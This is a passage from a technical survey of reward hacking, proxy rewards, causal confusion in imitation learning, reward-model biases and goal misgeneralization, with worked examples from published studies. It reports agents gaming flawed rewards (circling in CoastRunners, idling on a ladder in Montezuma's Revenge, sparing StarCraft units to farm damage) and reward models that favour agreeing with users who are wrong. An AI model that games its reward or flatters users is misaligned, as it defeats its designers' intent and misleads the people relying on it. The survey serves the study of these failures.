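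To avoid reward hacking, the proxy must have a surface that coincides with that of the true reward, and both returns must rise on the same side of it. Otherwise the proxy would reverse every comparison. The last step of the proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses linearity again to extend the agreement around one point to all the other policies.

A change in behaviour can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Suppose the true reward gives a cleaning robot 1 point for each of three rooms it cleans, while the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, its true return is 1.5 and its proxy return is 1. If the attic's probability then rises by 0.1 and the kitchen's falls by 0.2, the proxy return rises to 1.1 and the true return falls to 1.4.

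Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that a good algorithm would produce does not avoid the problem. The theorem still holds for policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from the slopes of the two returns. If some change to a policy raises one return while lowering the other, a small step in that direction produces a reversed pair.

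Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomise, are different. For almost any finite set and any true reward, there is a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward and never reverses a pair. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses some pair and stopping at the first tie, because a pair must tie before it reverses. In the table, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 makes the second and third policies tie while the first stays ahead, which gives the two-room proxy. Lowering it further would reverse the second and third policies.

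The word "almost" is needed because the original theorem, which required only two policies with different visit counts, was missing a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, any non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so a second non-trivial reward either gives the same ranking or reverses it.

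The finite case is of limited use to designers because it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and theirs may not be one. Methods such as PPO also train policies that output probabilities, so training takes place in the kind of space where the theorem applies.

### From hackable to hacked

The theorem shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the cleaning example, the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise among the three policies. But the policy that scores highest on that proxy still cleans all three rooms, so an agent that maximised it would do what the owner wants.

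The definition also counts reversals that nobody need worry about, such as those that involve a tiny difference in return or a policy that no training run would find. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. If it neglected the dishes, it would score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether the trained policy will do well or badly just from knowing that a pair is hackable. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that also depends on how the algorithm searches and for how long.

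A less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, looks at where the proxy leads. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets it out. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward, so that it is a reasonable thing to train on. It is then hackable if the policy $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ that maximises it does worse than some reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

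Among the three cleaning policies and their mixtures, the two-room proxy passes this test whatever the reference.

This definition fits the ordinary meaning of reward hacking better, but it assumes that training reaches the maximum proxy reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how training can fail even when the proxy ranks the best output first. If a bad output earns more proxy reward than the policy's current average, but less than the best output, policy-gradient training can stall near the bad output.

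How often hacking happens is therefore an empirical question. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and Skalse and colleagues report that training on them led to hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats a rise in proxy performance alongside a fall in true performance as a working but incomplete sign of trouble, because an agent may exploit the proxy from the start, in which case true performance doesn't fall.

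### Paying for means as well as ends

Designers who want an agent to reach a distant goal often use a proxy that rewards it for getting closer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The model has three states. The agent earns 0 per step in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state, and a large reward $M$ in the terminal state, which is the goal. It must pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal. The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, so the agent waits there for $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. It can leave the instrumental state for the goal immediately or stay for any number of steps. From the goal it always returns to the common state. The agent's task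 is to maximise its average reward per step over an endless run.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full tour lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns $20 - 1 = 19$. The best the agent can do is therefore about 0.19 per step. The worst policy enters the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

If the proxy reward is 1 instead of −1 in the instrumental state, and 20 at the goal, an agent making a tour collects 21 in proxy reward, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state gives 1 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy reward is then the worst policy by the true reward. The proxy reward per visit is twenty times as high at the goal, but the agent can visit the goal only about once every hundred steps.

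The harm depends on how hard the goal is to revisit, as the table shows for $M = 20$.

| $\epsilon$ | Steps per tour | True reward per step, touring | Proxy per step, touring | Proxy per step, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1 |

With this proxy, staying in the instrumental state is the better policy whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the same misplaced reward does no harm. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a reward of only 0.2 in the instrumental state, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, keeps the agent from leaving.

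People can easily reward an instrumental state by accident, because a state that leads to reward resembles a rewarding state. Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value as the total reward the best policy collects from that state onward, minus what it would collect at its long-run average rate. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental state has value 18.6 and the goal 19.8. A person who judged states by these values would find the instrumental state nearly as good as the goal, although its reward is $-1$ per step.

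Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ the value and $\beta$ the degree of conflation. A proxy with $\beta = 0.07$ pays about 0.37 per step for staying in the instrumental state and 0.20 per step for touring, so the agent stays. With $\beta = 0.05$ it would still tour. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the proxy's best policy earns −1 per step once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

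The theorem covers only this three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit a promising state with low reward, though they leave a general proof to others. Older cases fit this pattern. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. An agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored 20 per cent more than human players. As Dharna and colleagues observe, the agent would probably not have done this on a course without the lagoon, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the reward function alone.

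Paying for progress need not cause this. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add payments that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The designers assign each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an agent that enters a state of potential 1 from a state of potential 0 gains about 1. Staying there gains it almost nothing, and leaving again costs it 1. Circling therefore brings no profit. The method pays for changes in position, whereas the harmful proxy above pays the agent for being in a position.

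### Stuck on the ladder

The best-known case in a trained agent comes from Ibarz and colleagues. They trained agents on nine Atari games while fitting reward models to comparisons between clips. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models were updated throughout training. The frozen models' reward estimates rose dramatically while the game scores plummeted.

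In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a key and must climb a ladder to reach it. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for being about to succeed. The agent could not collect the key repeatedly, but it could remain on the ladder, so the top rung was the instrumental state.

In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and earned reward from the model but no points in the game. Sometimes it jumped toward the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the model may also have been rewarding near misses, which they consider a separate fault.

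Marklund and colleagues attribute such rewards to human judgement, since a person comparing two clips may prefer the one with better prospects. This is plausible in general but probably not what happened here, because most of the experiments used a simulated annotator that compared clips by the game's own score. The frozen models were probably trained with this annotator, since they came from the best of several runs and only the simulated annotator had several runs. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the rewards to timing. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and the models matched the true reward less well over such short intervals than over long ones, so an agent could exploit badly timed rewards. The agent's incentive is the same under either explanation, because the reward arrives before the achievement.

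Human judges caused a similar problem in Pong. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball go and taking an easy hit after the restart.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When the model kept learning, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, although scores still dropped for a time in some runs. This is good evidence for continuing to review the reward during training in Atari games, where annotators who can see the score can recognise bad play.

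### When the wrong rule pays best

In Pong, following the opponent earned about as much reward as following the ball. Under a faulty proxy such as Kangaroo's score, the wrong rule earns more reward than the right one, and its advantage can grow during training.

In the three-state model, the more often the agent stays in the instrumental state, the more proxy reward it would lose by moving on. Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, with a proxy that gives a reward of 1 in the instrumental state. For an agent that always moves on to the goal, staying one extra step is worth 0.8 more in proxy reward than moving at once, because the step gives 1 and the agent's long-run average is only 0.2. Training therefore makes staying more likely. For an agent that already stays nine times out of ten, the difference is 7.3. For one that always stays, it is 81, because moving on would give up 101 steps with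 a reward of 1 each for a single reward of 20.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar problem in the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' hit points or shields. When units could regrow their shields, the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. Suppose such a unit has 100 hit points and a shield of 50, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing the unit at once earns 150, but stripping its shield four times, letting it regrow in between, earns 200, and the agents can still kill the unit afterwards.

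In another of their cases, the reward itself relied on a cue. Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red, and rewarded it whenever the screen looked unlike any it had stored. This worked at first, because new places produce new screens, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Then it stopped in a part of the first town where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. This movement kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

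The animated corner of the town is a distinguishing situation, because "go to new places" and "look for new screens" lead to different actions there. Such situations help training reject a spurious rule when the reward is correct, but Whidden's reward reinforced the spurious rule instead. A larger variety of towns with moving scenery would only have given the agent more places to stop. Whidden solved the problem by changing the reward, raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

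## Wrong causes learned from human demonstrations and preferences

The reward models that kept agents on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge were neural networks trained on comparisons between clips. Such a network can learn a spurious rule before the agent even acts, and so can a network trained to copy an expert. A common form of this error is causal confusion, in which the network mistakes a feature that merely accompanies the right action or a high reward for its cause.

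### Copying an effect of the expert's action

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from an expert, trains a network on recordings of what the expert saw and did. The network learns to predict the action from the observation, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the road with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

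The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking well because drivers brake for many frames at a time. If a driver holds the brake for 50 frames, the light is already on for 49 of them. A network that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame and on the frame just after the driver lets go. The first error is the one that matters when the network drives, because the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that copies the light never starts braking.

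De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In Pong, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. Networks given the number predicted the expert's unseen moves better than networks without it, but scored lower when they played. The researchers also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but it drove little more than half as far and collided nearly twice as often.

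Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, reports an extreme case in a simulated drone. A network trained on about 5.5 million frames of an expert program flying through forests had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on unseen expert flights, but it completed none of 60 missions. Lee swapped single inputs between frames and found that the network was repeating its last command. Swapping that command changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the network relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

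### Finding the causes or correcting the shift

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of the features, then experimenting to find the right subset. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones that marks which features the network may use. During training, the program draws $G$ at random for each example and blanks out the features marked zero. The trained network then contains a policy $\pi_G$ for each of the $2^n$ subsets.

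Trying every subset is impractical, since even 14 features give 16,384 subsets. The method therefore runs the policy for one subset at a time, records the total reward for the episode, and estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. It then favours subsets with higher estimated reward. Alternatively, it can find the states where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. In two of the tasks, a hill-climbing car and a hopping robot, both versions identified the true causes, and the reward-based version needed only tens of episodes.

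The method works less well when each input mixes several features, as the pixels of an image do, so for the Atari games a separate network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Asking the expert also did not work well in those games. The version that worked there needs the game's reward, which imitation learning is meant to do without.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the problem to distribution shift rather than confusion about causes. The learner's own actions lead it into situations the expert rarely met, and its errors there lead to more such situations. The paper argues that confusion about causes would persist with unlimited data only if the expert acted on something the learner could not observe. In the braking example, the network can see the pedestrian, so on this account recordings with enough pedestrians and no brake light would teach it to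 brake.

Lee's results partly support both sides. Lee also trained the drone with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into, so that the training data match what the learner will meet. The share of successful missions rose from zero to 21.1 per cent, but further rounds did not improve it, and the networks still copied the last command on expert flights. Correcting the mismatch therefore helped but did not remove the shortcut, at least in one simulator with one training run per method.

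### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

Whatever its name, this family of failures "remains a standing hazard of imitation learning", according to Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They study a large robot model that stays fixed while a small second network learns to correct it. When the robot goes wrong, a human operator takes over. The small network learns to output the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the action $a_b$ that the large model intended:

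$$\Delta = a_h - a_b.$$

The robot then executes $a_b + \Delta$, the large model's action plus the small network's correction. The right correction is the operator's action minus $a_b$, so the small network can learn to subtract $a_b$ if it receives it as input, which seems natural because that is the action it has to correct. Suppose the operator would turn a joint to 32 degrees. The right correction is 2 if the large model outputs 30, and 7 if it outputs 25. A network that outputs 32 minus the large model's angle is correct both times, but the robot then turns the joint to 32 degrees whatever the large model outputs.

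Guo and colleagues prove that the small network's task is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. In the brake-light case, the shortcut is slightly wrong on the training data, so a better rule exists. Here the shortcut solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of additional data would reveal an error in it. More data could still make the small network a better clone of the operator, but it would not make the network use what the large model has already learned.

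In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a small network that received the intended action lowered the success rate to 40 per cent. Giving the small network only the size of the intended movement, instead of the full action, raised it to 95 per cent.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Instead of copying an expert, a network can learn a reward from people's comparisons of two trajectories, or of two responses from a language model. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the reward model's scores into the probability that a person prefers $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$:

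$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_B) - r(\tau_A))}}.$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of a trajectory. Two trajectories with equal sums each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a trajectory whose sum is higher by 2 has a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

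The formula includes which trajectory people chose but not why they chose it. A learned reward can therefore raise the probability of the recorded choices by using any feature that tends to differ between the preferred and rejected trajectories, whether or not people care about that feature.

### High learned reward, low true reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how badly preference-based reward learning can fail. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on a known true reward, then mixed different amounts of random action into its behaviour to produce 324 trajectories of varying quality. They compared every pair of trajectories,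 52,326 in all, and used the true reward to label each comparison, so the labels contained no human error.

They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. Each pair in the table lists the learned-reward policy's figure first.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
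| Feeding | 98% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reward models were accurate on new comparisons, but they scored the bad policies higher than the good ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore successfully optimized a faulty reward.

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward includes $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to $-d$. The two are equal when $d$ is positive, but 10 centimetres behind the mouth $-|d|$ is −10 and $-d$ is +10, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

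This failure has two stages. First, the reward model learns the wrong rule from data in which that rule is almost always right, so the mistake hardly affects its accuracy. Policy training then raises the learned reward in any way it can, and the largest gains come from behaviour that the reward model overrates. Such behaviour can be rare in the comparisons but become normal for the trained policy. In these tasks the learned reward was a hackable proxy, and ordinary training found a policy that exploited it.

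### What makes the learned reward worse

Irrelevant features caused much of the failure in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the reward model also received the joint angles and speeds. Good states in the comparisons happened to be slightly faster, so the reward model learned to favor speed. The policy could move far faster than anything in those comparisons, and it did so by folding the arm and spinning. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features Tien and colleagues removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model had misused a relevant feature, the spoon's position.

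The researchers also simulated noisy preferences, from people who sometimes choose at random, give less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skip pairs in which both trajectories are bad, or get one label in ten wrong. The resulting policies became much worse, although accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. In one experiment, this happened with fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong. In the feeding task, a reward model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one trained without noise in the situations used for comparisons (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.164 against 0.130). Testing both models on more comparisons of the original kind would therefore have favoured the worse one.

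The reward model's inputs may also omit something people care about. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of these inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. With the food included, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

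Collecting more comparisons did not solve the problem in the three tasks, though it did help in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Penalizing the policy for leaving familiar situations failed because the policy learned to exploit flaws in the penalty also. Repeatedly updating the reward model with comparisons from the current policy did not help either, although it had stopped persistent reward hacking in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Tien and colleagues describe their test of this method as preliminary, and it added only ten trajectories per round, so it is weak evidence against the approach.

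### Choosing comparisons that separate the rules

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with known spurious cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded trajectories mostly go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. In the other three, an object's usual place or colour indicates the goal in 90 per cent of training cases.

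The method chooses the trajectory whose ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. People then compare it with trajectories in an ordered list until it has a place there, which implies how it compares with all the others. This should make people more likely to compare still water at the goal with still water elsewhere, the comparison that separates the two rules.

In a world with a row of lava to cross, the method achieved an average return of 17.7 over five runs, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The standard runs also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12.8 compared with 2.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of runs that settled on the spurious cue, so chance differences between runs could decide which rule the reward model learned. They describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong. No method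 did well in the world where the agent had to find a door.

Another option is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains the reward model to base each preference on the reason given for it, and reports much less causal confusion than training on comparisons alone. The reasons supply what the Bradley–Terry formula leaves out, but collecting them adds work to each comparison.

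### Length, confidence and agreement in language models

Reward models for language models also respond to features that merely accompany good answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model preferred correct answers to wrong ones far more often when the correct answers were padded. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for length, too often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

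All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. They also tended to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model judged correctly on its own, the model agreed with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases after training. For length, for example, they compared the network's internal activations for long and short answers, found the direction that separated them, and subtracted it. The method worked for length and expressed uncertainty, and in some models for the position of an answer in a list, with little loss of accuracy. It did not work for agreement, which is a spurious signal only when the user is wrong. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

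Such a bias can reach a product. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy style, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human comparisons.

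Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a learned reward minus a length penalty. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from shorter answers leaving less room to work out a fact, rather than from overconfidence.

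A formula that Lamparth and colleagues use shows why tests of the reward model miss such effects. Training of this kind usually holds the policy near the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy for prompt $x$ then gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a kind that the reward model overrates by $7\beta$, and all the others have equal rewards. The factor $e^7$ is about 1,100, so after training that kind makes up about 52 per cent of responses. A test on the original model's responses would meet it once in a thousand.

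Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the policy worse, even if the testers know the true reward. Testers also need to examine what the policy produces after training and measure features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

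## Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

The learned rewards above misled agents because the rewards were wrong. The CoinRun agents had a correct reward, 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, but they ran to the end of the level rather than to the coin. Their failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

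### Wrong goals and lost skills

Suppose three agents have learned to solve a maze in which the goal never moves, and a tester then moves both the goal and the starting square. The first agent is robust and finds the goal wherever it is. The second has only memorized a sequence of moves, so it loses its competence and gets stuck or wanders. The third takes the shortest route to where the goal used to be, which shows that it is still competent but has misgeneralized its goal.

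Langosco, Koch and colleagues drew this contrast in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also gave the first demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. They argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lost skill, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach very bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. They also distinguish the problem from reward hacking, since an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on, while an agent that hacks a faulty reward scores well on it.

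The problem can arise only if training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and some proxy goal correlates with the true reward in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a proxy goal has the same optimal policies as the true goal in every training situation, a process that checks only for capable, optimal behaviour in training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy competently everywhere.

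### Agents and devices

Saying that a policy "pursues" the wrong goal requires a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from merely moving. Langosco and colleagues borrow one from Orseau, McGill and Legg, who compare the hypothesis that an agent with some goal produced a trajectory with the hypothesis that a device did. A device is a policy that maps observations to actions without any goal.

Let $P(\tau \mid R)$ be the probability that an agent pursuing the reward function $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $P(\tau \mid d)$ the probability that the device $d$ would. Each explanation is a mixture, which averages over all the candidates:

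$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\,P(\tau \mid d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are priors for how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there satisfy $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. We can also infer the policy's apparent goal from the same formula, because the probability of $R$ given the trajectory is proportional to $\eta(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)$.

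Assuming that an agent has a goal can make a long series of moves much more probable. For example, a walk of 14 moves might follow the only shortest path to one of 300 squares. If every square is equally likely to be the goal and agents make no mistakes, the agent mixture gives this walk a probability of about 1 in 300. A device that picks each move at random from four directions would produce it with a probability of 1 in $4^{14}$, or about 1 in 270 million.

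Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures in a 20-by-20 grid world, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. The agents headed for their goal but made some random moves. The devices' only input was the kind of square in the direction of their last move. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the behaviour more probable.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
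|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure separates the wanderer from the others, as it should. However, the researchers scripted all four behaviours, including the misgeneralizing "policy" that took the shortest path to the old position. The result shows that the measure works on clear cases, but a trained network's behaviour may fall somewhere between them.

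The researchers point out that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose. In a grid world, the squares are a natural set of candidates. In CoinRun, the candidates include reaching the coin, reaching the end of the level, moving right and touching a tall wall, and nobody can list them all. If an agent's goal is missing from the list, the method may classify the agent as a device. The computation also quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the method does not fit systems made up of several agents. Langosco and colleagues therefore proposed a plausible goal for each trained agent and checked it by watching what the agent did.

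The other half of the definition, which requires low reward, is even vaguer. The second and fourth rows of the table have the same result, so only the reward distinguishes the misgeneralizing agent from the robust one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward, and proposes two reference points that could help. The baseline value is what the designers would get if they deployed no agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as random blocks replacing a city in Minecraft. Performance below the baseline does harm, and it becomes more catastrophic as it approaches the orthogonal value.

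By this standard, the CoinRun failure is mild. The return with no agent is 0 and the reward is never negative, so an agent that misses every coin does no worse than no agent. The experiment does demonstrate a mechanism that could do harm elsewhere.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates new levels so that agents cannot memorise them. Except where they say otherwise, they trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

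In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end. They had learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles because their training was varied, but since the coin never moved, they could not learn whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level.

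An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, which suggests that the coin influenced them at least weakly. "Move right" therefore describes most of their behavior, but it is probably not the whole rule they learned.

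The researchers then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2 per cent, about 2,000 levels in 100,000, was enough to make the agents far better at going to the coin, and larger shares helped further.

Agents trained in a maze also learned a proxy, and this one was harder to remove. A mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and after training it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, whose size they increased step by step from 1 to 16. The agents relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an imperfect guide to where the cheese was.

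In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn to find it by location. At test time, the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because an agent meant to seek yellow things would have generalized correctly. The reward was consistent with both goals, so the agent could not have learned from training which one the designers intended.

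In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an attractive goal because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests.

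This case shows why the missing threshold for low reward matters. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999, so an agent that opens a chest 50 steps late loses only about 5 per cent of the chest's discounted reward, while an agent that gets stuck on the inventory and never opens the chest loses all of it. Both agents overvalue keys, but it is doubtful that the one that opens the chest late earns low reward.

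### An actor and a critic with different goals

In CoinRun, PPO's actor and critic learned different things. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher when the agent stood just before the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued. If it had, the agent would have stopped at the wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right through it, away from the spot its critic valued most.

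Training could not have revealed this difference. The coin lay beside a solid wall and touching the coin ended the level, so "go right" and "go to the wall" always led to the same place. The result favours "move right" as a description of the actor, since an agent aiming for the wall would have had no reason to leave it. It also means that repairing the critic might not repair the behaviour, because the actor could have learned something else even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. The actor and critic can therefore have different goals within the same agent, and only the actor's affects what the agent does after training.

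### Which goal an agent learns

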